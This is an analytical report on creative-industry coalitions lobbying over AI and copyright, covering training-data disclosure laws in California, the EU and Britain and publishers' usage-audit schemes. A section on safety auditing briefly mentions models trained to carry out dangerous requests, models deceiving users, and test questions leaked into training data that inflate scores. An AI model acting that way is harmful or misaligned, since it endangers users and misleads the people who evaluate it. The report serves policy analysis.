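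The opponents lost, although their alliance of businesses and civil society groups looked stronger on paper. Earlier research had found that such alliances do better than either group alone when an issue gets a lot of public attention. In *Undermining lobbying coalitions*, a study in the *Journal of European Public Policy*, Heermann (2024) investigated why this one lost by tracing the lobbying step by step and analysing what members of the European Parliament said in their debates.

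The opponents won the first vote in the summer of 2018, when the Parliament rejected the draft. The directive's supporters then attacked the alliance, calling the activists "Silicon Valley's useful idiots". The activists came under pressure to distance themselves from the technology companies, and by late 2018 the alliance had broken up. When the activists organised street protests on their own, legislators dismissed them with the same charge.

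Supporters also presented the directive as a defence of European culture against American capitalism and of "digital sovereignty", Europe's control over its own digital affairs. This framing appealed to both left and right, and it split the social democrats, who had sided with civil society groups in earlier copyright debates. The Parliament passed the directive in March 2019. According to Heermann, opponents were five votes short of stopping it.

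With a margin that small, the attack on the activists could have decided the result, but so could several other things. The directive's supporters had better access from the start. Corporate Europe Observatory is a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Its *Copyright Directive* (2018) counts 765 declared meetings on copyright between lobbyists and the European Commission since November 2014. The record labels' federation, IFPI, had the most, with 37, and Google came seventh.

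National differences mattered too. Kemmerling's *Saving the internet* compared newspaper articles and tweets about the directive in eight languages. Arguments about fair pay for artists caught on much more in the French debate than in the German one, where people worried more about censorship. Kemmerling attributes this partly to French newspapers already being more critical of big technology companies, and partly to French creative businesses being small. Newspaper publishers employed about 17 people on average in France and 236 in Germany, so it was easier in Germany to dismiss the directive's supporters as big business. Trade bodies therefore have good reason to put individual creators in front. The speakers at the Human Artistry Campaign's launch included a voice actor and a singer-songwriter.

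The study also suggests a risk for AI safety campaigners who ally with record labels and newspaper groups. AI companies can accuse them of serving someone else's commercial interests, as the labels' allies accused digital rights activists of doing in 2018.

### What carried over to AI

Several organisations went from that fight into the AI campaigns. IFPI joined the Human Artistry Campaign at its launch. PRS for Music, a British collecting society, had belonged to Europe For Creators, which lobbied legislators in the earlier fight, and had joined the Human Artistry Campaign by June 2023. In the United States, SAG-AFTRA had joined a 15-member music coalition that asked the Copyright Office for reform of the safe harbour. At least six of the 15 members were on the Human Artistry Campaign's launch list.

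Appeals to national interest also carried over. The British coalition wants a "sovereign UK AI industry" and warns against giving free data to mostly American companies. In the United States, the Digital Creators Coalition told the Patent and Trademark Office that copyright exceptions abroad would draw AI investment out of the country and help foreign companies steal American work. Both coalitions oppose the same kind of exception, so the national argument seems to depend mostly on which government they are addressing.

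The directive that rightsholders had fought for also contained the text and data mining exception that AI developers now rely on in Europe. In its evidence, the British coalition cites Axel Voss, who steered the directive through the European Parliament, as saying that using the exception for mass AI scraping is a "misunderstanding". The coalition presents the European opt-out as an example of what Britain should avoid.

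### Experience or present interest?

Financial interest is a simpler explanation than past experience for what these groups want from AI companies. Record labels would want to be paid even if they had never dealt with Napster.

The groups do mention the past. Richard Burgess, who led the American independent labels' association, said at the Human Artistry Campaign's launch that its members would not stand aside while "Big Tech once again defines the rules". The RIAA's Mitch Glazier said "we have seen the costs before" of rushing ahead without respect for the law. But these were only two of the eight leaders quoted in the announcement, and such statements are weak evidence of the past's influence, because a demand for money is more persuasive when presented as a lesson from history.

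Groups without that history have signed the same principles. Hockey players never lost sales to file sharing, but their union wants consent and payment for imitations of its members. Companies with the same history also disagree. Universal, Warner and Sony all went through the disputes over Napster and YouTube, yet Universal prefers a walled garden, Warner accepts limited downloads and Sony hasn't licensed its recordings to Suno or Udio. These examples suggest that what groups ask for depends more on their present interests than on past disputes.

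Experience better explains who organised first. Photographers and illustrators faced the problem earlier. Image generators were already in wide use in 2022, and Getty sued Stability in January 2023, whereas the music generator Udio didn't open to the public until April 2024. Even so, the music industry led the first large campaign. Its trade bodies had lobbied together for years over the safe harbour and already knew whom to contact. They also have much more money than photographers' associations, which may have mattered as much as that experience.

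Danish and British newspapers have similar interests, but the Danes negotiate with AI companies through the body they had already set up to bargain with search and social media companies, while the British newspapers in SPUR make their own deals. Earlier experience with platforms is only part of the explanation, because Danish law and the small Danish-language market may also make joint bargaining more attractive.

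Australia's proposals, by contrast, test whether the groups want only payment. In 2026 its government was considering statutory licensing, which would let developers use works without permission if they paid a fee set under the law. It was also considering extended collective licensing, in which a collecting body's licence covers owners who never joined it, though they can usually opt out. Either scheme could pay owners whom AI companies would never approach.

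The Digital Creators Coalition rejected both in a letter to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on 2 November. It argued that owners who cannot refuse a licence cannot negotiate a proper price, and that creators would get a tiny fraction of what their work is worth. It also pointed out that India had considered a statutory licence earlier in the year and had not proceeded after opposition from the US government, creative groups and the technology industry. AI developers and large rightsholders can agree on opposing a statutory licence because both would rather negotiate privately than let a government set the price.

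The coalition's position fits the labels' experience with YouTube, where refusing a licence did not keep their songs off the site. But it also fits the current interests of companies with large catalogues, which can expect more from private deals. Collecting societies, which earn their income from collective licences, emphasise payment to creators. CISAC (2023), a letter from their international confederation and others, calls for global solutions to ensure that AI companies pay human creators. Here too, an organisation's business predicts its position better than its history does.

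### Creators against companies

The Human Artistry Campaign's third principle requires the copyright owner's permission for training, but the performer's own consent for the use of a voice or likeness. A label that owns a recording can therefore approve training on it without asking the singer. The principle does not address whether the singer should have a say in that decision, which is the question that most divides the campaign's members.

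Singers and songwriters objected once the labels began to sell licences to AI companies. *Global Artists Groups Demand Musicians Consent In AI Deals* (Houghton, 2026) describes an open letter from 31 artists', songwriters' and managers' groups in June 2026. The signatories complained that labels and publishers were telling artists under existing contracts that they would be included in AI deals unless they objected, and that new artists had to accept broad AI clauses to sign a contract. The groups called for an end to both practices. They also wanted artists to be able to refuse without penalty and to see how the artist, the label and the AI company would divide the revenue.

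Five of the groups, including the Music Artists Coalition and Songwriters of North America, had been on the Human Artistry Campaign's launch list alongside the RIAA. They were now demanding from the labels what the campaign had demanded from AI developers.

The American Federation of Musicians belongs to both the Human Artistry Campaign and the Digital Creators Coalition. The union and the RIAA both signed the Digital Creators Coalition's September 2025 letter, about eight months before the union sued Universal and Warner over their AI licences. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*, Warner accused the union of trying to put a "judicial thumb" on the scales in their contract talks. The union then launched a public campaign, *Human Made Human Paid*, ahead of the next round of talks on 3 November 2026. It wants consent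 and pay for musicians, and wants them to be named if their work trains a model. PYMNTS reports that Universal responded to the lawsuit by saying it had been "leading the charge for legislation" to protect artists. That fairly describes Universal's support for laws against voice cloning, but it doesn't address a complaint about unpaid session musicians.

The union and the labels still have reason to lobby together. If a legislature allows unlicensed training, they will have no licence fees to share. They can oppose a copyright exception without first agreeing on how to divide those fees.

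British creators have also organised separately from companies. All 23 member organisations of the Creators' Rights Alliance signed a letter in October 2026 urging Australia to reject a system that would let AI companies train on works unless creators opt out, according to the alliance's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026). Individuals would find such an opt-out hardest to use, since they have no staff to track every developer. In January 2026, five bodies for authors, illustrators, musicians, photographers and actors published a joint report on AI. One of its backers presented it to freelance journalists at a meeting in Parliament that June. The meeting's host, the MP John McDonnell, told them "We're not getting very far" in securing firm commitments to legislate, as The Freelance's *ʻNo means no’* (2026) reports.

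Eighteen people from film, television and media founded a similar group in Hollywood, the Creators Coalition on AI, and more than 500 others signed up at its launch, according to PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026). The founders had been preparing it for months, and FutureParty reports that they decided to go public after Disney announced an agreement with OpenAI that "completely blindsided" the industry. Such a deal gives a studio a partner in the AI business, while its writers and crew may learn of it only from the news.

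### Large and small owners

A trade body can represent very different businesses as long as it talks about copyright in general. The News/Media Alliance has more than 2,200 members, from the largest news publishers to hyperlocal papers, according to its *Response to the Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025). All of them can oppose an exception for AI training. They would find it harder to agree on a licensing scheme, because the largest members can license their work on their own and the smallest mostly can't.

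European publishers disagreed about the 2019 directive's new right for publishers. Axel Springer and the main press associations wanted it, while European Innovative Media Publishers, an association of smaller outlets, criticised it. A group of 169 academics warned that the right might strengthen media conglomerates and global platforms at the expense of smaller companies.

The Digital Creators Coalition's opposition to statutory licensing also suits large owners best. A photographer with no offer from any AI company loses little if she can no longer refuse one. Performers might even gain if the rate were high enough and the money went to them directly, as some royalties from American online radio do.

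These differences may soon matter more in Britain. In March 2026 the government said it no longer preferred an opt-out system for AI training. That gave the Creative Rights in AI Coalition much of what it was formed to get, but the remaining issues were harder. In the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter sent in October, the chair of the culture committee, Caroline Dinenage, asked ministers what they were doing about transparency, labels on AI-generated content and collective licensing for smaller and independent creators. Coalition members have different interests on collective licensing, at least.

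### The case against stronger copyright

Many of the digital rights groups, libraries and authors who opposed the labels over platforms also oppose them over AI. Re:Create (2017), an American coalition for what it calls balanced copyright, now lists AI as an issue alongside link taxes and the safe harbour. In its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), Authors Alliance speaks for authors who want to share their work widely.

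One of their objections is that strict rules catch lawful work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) made this argument against an earlier American copyright bill. It argued that automatic filters can mistake one musician's performance for another's when both play the same piece on the same instruments, and that small creators depend on the sites that would have to install these filters.

Another objection is that only large companies can afford to comply. In the European debate, the European Copyright Society, a network of academics, warned that a duty to filter uploads would favour YouTube, which already had a filter. The same could happen in AI, where OpenAI can pay for large catalogues but a university laboratory may not be able to.

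The coalitions answer that unlicensed training itself favours the rich. The Digital Creators Coalition calls an exception "state-sanctioned theft" and a transfer of private property to well-funded AI companies. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition's *Principles and Statement* argues that AI companies already pay for the electricity in their data centres and should pay for creative work too. These arguments are a good reply to OpenAI, but they work poorly against libraries and universities, which have far less money. Both coalitions also warn that AI models could collapse without a steady supply of human work. That is less convincing, because models have improved very quickly without any general duty to pay for training material.

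Supporters of strong copyright have sometimes attacked their critics' motives. CreativeFuture accused the Electronic Frontier Foundation of hypocrisy in 2020, two years after the "useful idiots" campaign in Brussels. CreativeFuture (2019) had made a better argument to Congress, that mid-sized and smaller creators suffer from piracy but often can't get the anti-piracy tools that platforms offer to larger ones. This argument is better because it addresses the claim that copyright enforcement only helps big companies.

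There is some room for compromise over research. The British coalition asked its government to rule out a *commercial* text and data mining exception. The Digital Creators Coalition's 2025 letter also objected to unlicensed training for commercial purposes, although it opposed exceptions for AI training in general. A rule that let universities and libraries copy works for non-commercial research would meet part of the critics' case. Legislators would have to prevent AI companies from then using the results, as such companies did with the nonprofit LAION's list of pictures.

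## What would creative-sector groups make AI companies disclose about training data?

The Human Artistry Campaign and the Creative Rights in AI Coalition both call for training-data disclosure. The rules in force in California and the European Union require developers to publish only a general description of their training data. AB 412 in California, the TRAIN Act in Congress and an amendment to a British data bill would go further by letting copyright owners find out whether a developer used a particular work, but none of them has become law.

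### California's public summaries

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires AI developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. It applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, free or paid, if the system was released in 2022 or later. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* lists the twelve items the summary must cover, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size and when the developer collected them. Developers must also state whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic (software-generated) data, but they do not have to list individual works.

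The act sets no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state would probably use its unfair competition law to enforce the act, and that California's Justice Department has requested money for enforcement.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs. It lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI says the data may include copyrighted works and personal information. It doesn't name any datasets, which seems inconsistent with the duty to give "sources or owners", although the statute doesn't specify how precisely a source must be identified.

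Anthropic has posted a summary too. LawAI, a legal research group, describes both companies' disclosures as general, especially OpenAI's. *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, from the newsletter Model Republic, argues that companies should follow the spirit of the law, not just meet its formal requirements. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), from the law firm Goodwin, says other developers may well copy these first examples.

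Elon Musk's xAI has sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it. The company argues that the state is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continues, and criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November.

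LawAI points out that if California accepts summaries as vague as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to show that compliance exposes its trade secrets. That would help the state defend the law in court, but creators would learn almost nothing about the training data from such summaries.

### AB 412 and the right to ask

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 412 to let owners find out about their own works in AI training data. The Concept Art Association, the National Association of Voice Actors and SAG-AFTRA sponsored the bill. Its other supporters were mostly creators' groups and included no record-label association or stock library. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes the 11 June 2026 version of the bill.

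Under that version, a developer whose model is in commercial use in California would put a request form on its website. An owner would prove their identity and enter the registration numbers of their works. The developer would then have 30 days to search its training data for those works, including cropped, resized or converted copies, and send the owner a list of the works it found. An owner could ask about many works in one request, but could normally make only one request per quarter for each model.

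The bill covered only works registered with the U.S. Copyright Office and sound recordings from before February 1972. Copyright exists without registration, so this left out a great deal of protected work. The bill also exempted some models, including those that universities or government bodies develop and use solely for non-commercial research, and those trained only on free public datasets or only on licensed works.

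An owner who got no proper answer could sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever was greater. Each day of delay would count as a separate violation. In late June, Bauer-Kahan agreed to give developers a 30-day warning period to correct a violation before the owner could sue.

The bill had started out much stricter. CalMatters' *AB 412* collects the official summaries of successive versions. An early version required developers to document every copyrighted work they had trained on, along with its owner, and to answer requests within seven days. Later versions limited this to works the developer knew about and extended the deadline to 30 days. The June version dropped the duty to keep a list. Bauer-Kahan told the Senate privacy committee that its amendments "significantly narrow the bill", according to the CalMatters transcript.

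The bill failed despite these concessions. The Assembly had passed it by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, and the Senate judiciary committee approved it 12–0 in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. But on 13 August the Senate's appropriations committee, which reviews bills for their cost to the state, held it in committee. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026) records the decision without a reason. Lawmaking for the two-year session ended that month, so supporters will need a new bill.

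*OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that OpenAI's copyright counsel, Mark Gray, told California legislators not to make developers disclose to copyright holders whether their works were in the training data. Gray cited OpenAI's contract with the Associated Press as evidence that companies were already working with copyright owners, but such a contract doesn't help an illustrator whom OpenAI has never contacted.

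### The TRAIN Act's subpoena

The federal TRAIN Act would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained on their work ask the clerk of a federal court for a subpoena. The owner would have to swear that the purpose was to protect their rights, but wouldn't need to file a lawsuit or persuade a judge first. The developer would then have to hand over copies of the owner's works from its training data, or records that identify them with certainty.

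If a developer ignored the subpoena, courts would presume that it had copied the work. In a later infringement suit, the developer would have to disprove the copying, which the owner normally has to prove. This could matter more than a fine to a company facing many claims. The presumption would not decide those claims, because a developer can admit copying and still win on fair use.

The TRAIN Act depends on owners coming forward, whereas under the CLEAR Act developers would have to report whether or not anyone had asked.

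### Europe's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks, to publish a summary of the content used to train it. This includes providers of free, open-source models. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty began. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026.

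The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a standard form that providers must use. The form requires much more detail about material from the open web than AB 2013 does. A provider must name and link to each large public dataset it used. It must also list the top 10 per cent of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from them, though small companies can list fewer.

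The form requires less detail about other sources, to protect trade secrets. For data licensed from rightsholders, a provider only has to state that it has licences and whether they cover text, images, audio or video. It must name other private datasets only if they are publicly known. The Commission decided that a list of individual works would go beyond the "summary" that the AI Act requires. It recommends but does not require that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that isn't listed in the summary.

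In *EU transparency obligations for AI providers have come into force*, the Danish Rights Alliance (Rettighedsalliancen) sees a loophole for pirated material. It says developers have downloaded books from illegal file-sharing services without using a crawler, so they might report them under "other sources", where a general description is enough. The concern is reasonable, given what came out about pirated books in the suits against Anthropic and Meta.

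Large developers were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries. They assessed five summaries from other developers. Four passed, including those from the open-source company Hugging Face and the research project Swiss AI, but Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

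OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began. In August, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that many of the published summaries were very hard to find. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and IBM among those for which the lab couldn't find a summary, although some of these summaries may exist.

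A published summary can still give little detail. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names one large public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl. Instead of listing domains, it gives only types of site, such as academic repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". Asked whether it had licensed data from rightsholders, OpenAI ticked neither yes nor no, but added a third box marked "Other" and wrote about its "broad partnerships". Leaving out the domain list clearly falls short of the template. The Commission can now demand corrections, and its response will show how useful the European rule is to rightsholders.

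*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes an "enforcement gap" between what laws require and what companies do. It also identifies an "impact gap", meaning that published information may not change how developers behave or what the public understands.

### Why rightsholders rejected the code of practice

The AI Act also requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to collect only material they can lawfully access, to avoid known piracy sites and to respect opt-outs. They also promise to reduce the risk that their models produce infringing copies, and to give copyright owners a contact for complaints. OpenAI has signed. These promises are mostly about conduct rather than disclosure, and the code encourages companies to publish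 a summary of their copyright policy but does not require it.

A broad coalition of European authors', performers' and rightsholders' groups rejected the third draft of the code in March 2025 and said that no code would be better. They objected that the draft often asked for "reasonable efforts" where the law requires compliance, and that it required too few checks on datasets that developers get from third parties. They also disliked its heavy reliance on robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers that only a website's operator can change.

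At the end of July 2025, many of the same groups said that the final code, the template and the accompanying guidelines failed to protect their rights, and accused the Commission of largely ignoring their comments. Developers had lobbied too, and Meta refused to sign because it considered the code too demanding.

### Britain's postponed decision

In Britain, the dispute held up a bill that was mostly about other uses of data. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, proposed an amendment to the Data (Use and Access) Bill in 2025. It would have made developers tell copyright owners which works they had used and how they had obtained them. More than 400 people and organisations from the creative industries, including Elton John and Paul McCartney, signed a letter in support. The Lords backed the amendment on 12 May by 272 votes to 125.

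The government wanted to deal with AI and copyright separately, after its consultation. It used its majority in the House of Commons to remove the amendment, and the Lords sent back new versions several times before they gave way in June. The resulting act required the government only to publish a report and an economic impact assessment.

The report came out in March 2026 and postponed the decision again. The next month, Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* called on Parliament to create a legal duty to disclose training data, and it passed the 10,000 signatures needed for an official reply. The government answered on 27 August that transparency can help owners assert their rights, but that the creative industries disagree about what information developers should provide. It is reviewing best practice and has not ruled out a legal duty. For now, British law gives owners no special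 right to ask about training data.

### Objections and replies

On 1 June, EFF (2026) sent the California Senate a letter opposing AB 412. Its main objection was that it would be impossible for developers to keep the list of copyrighted works that the bill then required. EFF explained that the Copyright Office has no system for mass searches, and that one picture on the photo site Flickr may be registered while the next is not. Someone might also register a work after the developer had searched for it.

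Ten days later, the new version of the bill dropped the list. Owners would now supply their own registration numbers, so developers would no longer have to work out which of millions of pictures were registered. This addresses much of EFF's letter, but developers would still have to search enormous datasets for each owner's works.

How hard that would be depends on the company. The labels' search of Suno's training data shows automated matching is possible, at least for music, but a two-person company might not have the software or staff for it. EFF was especially worried about independent developers who modify existing models, because the exemption for universities and governments would not cover them. The June version applied to models available for "reasonably foreseeable commercial use". That wording helps hobbyists, but it probably still covers many free models that businesses can download.

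The good European summaries from small teams show that small developers can describe their data, but not that they could answer thousands of individual requests, which is a much bigger job. The sponsors replied that developers should welcome requests. The Concept Art Association argued that a developer could reassure owners whose works it hadn't used and offer the others a licence.

Industry groups also objected that AB 412 would expose trade secrets. A developer's answer to one copyright owner would reveal little, since it would cover only that owner's works. But owners with large catalogues could learn much more, and a group of owners who compared answers could work out a good part of what a developer had collected.

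EFF doubts that copyright owners need the bill. It argues that uncertainty about training data hasn't kept them out of court, citing the many copyright suits already under way. The judiciary committee replied that owners can only find out whether a developer used a specific work by suing, which many artists can't afford. The existing suits are evidence that some owners can sue, but they don't measure how many others never tried.

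The last major objection is that federal law preempts AB 412. Section 301 of the federal Copyright Act overrides state laws that create rights equivalent to copyright, such as a right to control copying. The committee thought AB 412 would probably survive this test because it wouldn't stop anyone from training on a work or make them pay for it. Courts can also strike down a state law that interferes with what Congress intended. Opponents argued that AB 412 would do so, since federal law already lets copyright owners get a subpoena in certain situations. The committee said it didn't know how a court would rule. The TRAIN Act avoids the problem because it would be a federal law.

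### A photographer with 2,000 pictures

Suppose an American photographer has published 2,000 pictures and registered 300 of them with the Copyright Office. The pictures appear on her website, in a stock library and, without her permission, on many other sites. She wants to know whether a large AI company trained on them.

| Rule | Pictures she could ask about | What she could learn | If the company doesn't comply |
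|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 (in force) | None | General sources and collection dates | The state could sue |
| AB 412 (held in committee) | 300 | Which of the 300 the company found | She could sue for $1,000 for each day of delay |
| TRAIN Act (proposed) | Up to 2,000 | Which of her pictures the company used | A court would presume copying |
| EU summary (in force) | None | Whether a site with her pictures was among the most heavily scraped | The Commission could fine it |
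| UK law | None | Nothing | No duty to break |

AB 2013 would help her only if the company named a public dataset that she could search herself. OpenAI's Californian summary doesn't.

Under AB 412, she could send one request for all 300 registered pictures. But the Copyright Office lets photographers register hundreds of pictures as a group, so her 300 might share a single registration number. EFF warned that group registrations contain little information about each picture. The company would need something else to search with, such as small thumbnails. The bill would let the company ask for reasonably necessary information, but not for copies good enough to train on.

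If the company found 120 of the pictures, she would receive a list of them. If it never replied, she would have to warn it and wait 30 days before suing. After a delay of 50 days, she could claim $50,000. If the company sent the list during the warning period, it would probably owe her nothing.

She would learn nothing about the other 1,700 pictures unless she registered them first. Registration takes time, money and some knowledge of American law, so the bill would work best for photographers who already routinely register their work.

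The TRAIN Act gives the right to copyright owners, so she could ask about all 2,000 works if she had some reason to believe the company had used them, such as finding them in a public dataset. The answer would still be worth more for the 300 she has registered. She has to register an American work before she can sue over it, and she can generally get fixed damages for each work only if she registered it before the copying began. For the rest, she would have to prove her actual losses.

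In Europe, registration makes no difference. Her website might make the list of domains, because the list ranks domains by amount of content and photographs are large files. She would then know that the company had scraped her site, but not which pictures it took. If it had licensed her work through the stock library, the summary would show only that it had licensed some images. She couldn't even learn from OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra whether her website was on the list.

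### What a safety auditor could learn

An auditor who owns none of the works and is looking for problems in the model would find the public summaries more useful, but mostly couldn't use the rights given to copyright owners.

**Personal data.** A model may repeat somebody's address or medical history that it memorised in training. Under AB 2013, developers must state whether their data include personal information, and OpenAI says some of its data may. An auditor who reads this would know to test for leaks but not which information to look for. A proper test compares the model's output with its training data. Researchers could measure how much GPT-J had memorised because its developers had published its training set. AB 412 and the TRAIN Act would not help someone whose address leaked, because copyright does not cover addresses.

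**Illegal images.** Training-data summaries in Europe must describe how the developer removed illegal material. OpenAI's answer includes hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. An auditor can't tell from that answer how well the filter worked. The duty to name large public datasets is more useful, because outsiders can then check the datasets themselves, as Stanford researchers did with LAION-5B.

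The list of domains would be the best evidence of biased sources, if developers supplied it. An auditor could see whether a model had learned about a country mostly from foreign websites, or about medicine from sites that sell supplements. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports "strong English coverage" and substantial amounts of other languages, but gives no figures. California makes a similar argument for AB 2013 in the xAI case, saying that summaries help people work out where a system's biases might come from. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting the law from the Knight Institute, a free-speech group, also defends it as a source of information for the public and not only for copyright owners.

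**Leaked test questions.** A model that saw a test's questions during training can score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Collection dates can help identify questions the model hasn't seen. OpenAI's summary gives 6 August 2026 as the latest collection date for GPT-6 Astra, so questions written after that should be new to the model. But the summary also covers later releases, which may have newer data. The legal database AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) shows that AB 2013 counts testing and validating a system as part of training it. A summary should therefore cover test data too, but it needn't reveal whether any test questions were also in the training data.

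AB 412 could also have helped people who write safety tests, provided they own the copyright in their questions. They could have registered a test and asked each developer whether it was in the training data, and the developer would have had to look for altered copies as well. The answer matters for safety, but neither the sponsors nor EFF mentioned this use.

In its European summary, OpenAI also names three earlier models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, whose output it used to train GPT-6 Astra. An auditor who knows of a fault in one of them has a reason to look for it in the new model.

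But none of these disclosures would show what a model can do. The auditor can't tell from a list of chemistry textbooks whether the model can combine what is in them into a workable plan for a weapon. Behaviour is just as hard to predict from data. A developer can train one copy of a model to refuse dangerous requests and another to carry them out, and both would have almost the same list of sources. A model's abilities also depend on the tools it has after release, such as web search or code execution, and the mandatory parts of the European summary leave out material that a model only looks up while answering. To find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack or deceive its user, the auditor has to test the model itself.

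## Do creative-sector groups ask for AI systems to be audited?

These groups mostly want to check how AI companies use their work, not what AI models can do. The main exception is a September 2026 call for mandatory independent audits (see the next section). People use "audit" for at least four kinds of check that publishers, broadcasters and artists already carry out or want. The table compares these with an independent frontier safety audit.

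| Check | Who checks | What they check | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage reporting | The AI company counts, and a publisher tries to verify the count | How often a product used an article | The publisher of that article |
| Publishers' tests of AI answers | Journalists | Whether answers about the news are accurate and well sourced | The public |
| Court-ordered inspection | The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts | Training data, chat logs and internal documents | The court and the lawyers, and the public only if a filing is open |
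| Certificates and labels | A certifying body, or software that reads the label | Whether a developer licensed its data, or where a picture came from | Customers and viewers |
| Frontier safety audit | An auditor independent of the developer | A model's capabilities, its safeguards and past incidents | The developer, and a regulator or the public if the rules require it |

Audits of frontier AI are fairly new. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with the White House that centres on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year. Such an auditor might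 test whether a model without its usual safeguards can help plan a cyberattack, try to get the same help from the public version, and read the company's records of earlier failures.

### How SPUR's usage reports work

SPUR, the publishers' coalition, released version 1.0 of its telemetry framework on 2 October 2026. Telemetry is data that a system automatically sends back about its own activity. Suppose a user asks a chatbot why train fares have gone up. The framework divides what happens to a newspaper's article into five events:

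1. **Retrieved.** The product fetches the article, either from the newspaper's site or from a copy that the AI company stored earlier.
2. **Grounded.** It loads the article into the material from which the model writes its answer.
3. **Cited.** The answer names the article or links to it.
4. **Presented.** The user sees part of the article, perhaps as an excerpt beside the answer.
5. **Engaged.** The user clicks the link, copies the text or does something else with it.

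The second event matters most for pricing, because a product may fetch many articles and use few. OpenAttribution, a closely related project, describes grounding as the point where an article starts to create value. If an AI agent fetched 30 of a publisher's articles and loaded three, a publisher that charged for every fetch would bill for 27 articles that contributed nothing to the answer.

Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* explains that, for each event, the AI company's software creates a short record of what happened, when, and to which piece of content. The first draft, in June, mainly covered text, and version 1.0 adds images, video and audio.

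In its *SPUR Content Telemetry Profile*, the SPUR Coalition has drafted separate conditions for calling a company "Compliant". The company must report each event individually and in real time, to a destination the publisher chooses, but it can qualify at any level of reporting. The lowest of the three levels in OpenAttribution's *Glossary* covers only retrieval, so a publisher who wants to know about grounding or citations would have to require that reporting in a licence.

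Companies can also choose how much of the conversation to reveal, from the full text of the question and answer to only which content the product used. The minimal option protects users' privacy, but a newspaper would not know what the user had asked or whether the chatbot had got the story right.

### Can a publisher check the count?

A publisher can check only the first event for itself. Its server logs visits, as does any network company, such as Cloudflare, that delivers its pages. An AI agent can attach an identification number to its request, which lets the publisher match the log entry to the AI company's report. A visit with no match suggests that the company's report is incomplete. This doesn't work when the product uses a stored copy, because the publisher's server then has no visit to record.

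The other four events happen inside the AI company's systems. Langer, a media journalist who interviewed SPUR's David Buttle in July, points out that the company reporting these events would also have to pay for them. The draft acknowledges the problem. Even a cryptographic signature would prove only who sent a report, and the report could still be false or incomplete.

Buttle says publishers should negotiate audit rights into their licences and independent firms should carry out the audits. He compares this to online advertising, where fraud fell as verification firms became standard. SPUR scheduled the first meeting of its technical committee for 15 October to work on "auditing and evidencing". In the meantime, a publisher could ask a chatbot questions that only its articles answer and check whether it receives the right reports.

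Musicians have a similar problem with streaming, because they can't count the plays themselves. The service reports its count to the label, which typically sends the artist a statement once or twice a year. Artists' contracts therefore usually let them hire an accountant to audit the label's books, within a few years of the statement and mostly at their own expense. The lawsuit over Eminem's download royalties grew out of such an audit, which showed in 2006 that the label had been paying his producers the lower of the two royalty rates in their contract.

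That audit found a wrong rate, but a wrong count would have been harder to find because the label's books contain only the figures the service supplied. American law addresses this problem for some songwriting royalties by giving the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects them from streaming services, the right to audit those services directly, at most once every three years. SPUR's reports would arrive much faster than royalty statements and be far more detailed, but news publishers have no collective body with a comparable right to check them.

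### Have AI companies adopted it?

No AI company had committed to the standard when SPUR released it. SPUR invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft to join an advisory board, but none had confirmed (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*). Google said it often talks to SPUR, and the other four did not respond to questions. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have started to offer their own usage reports, but publishers can't easily compare them because the formats differ.

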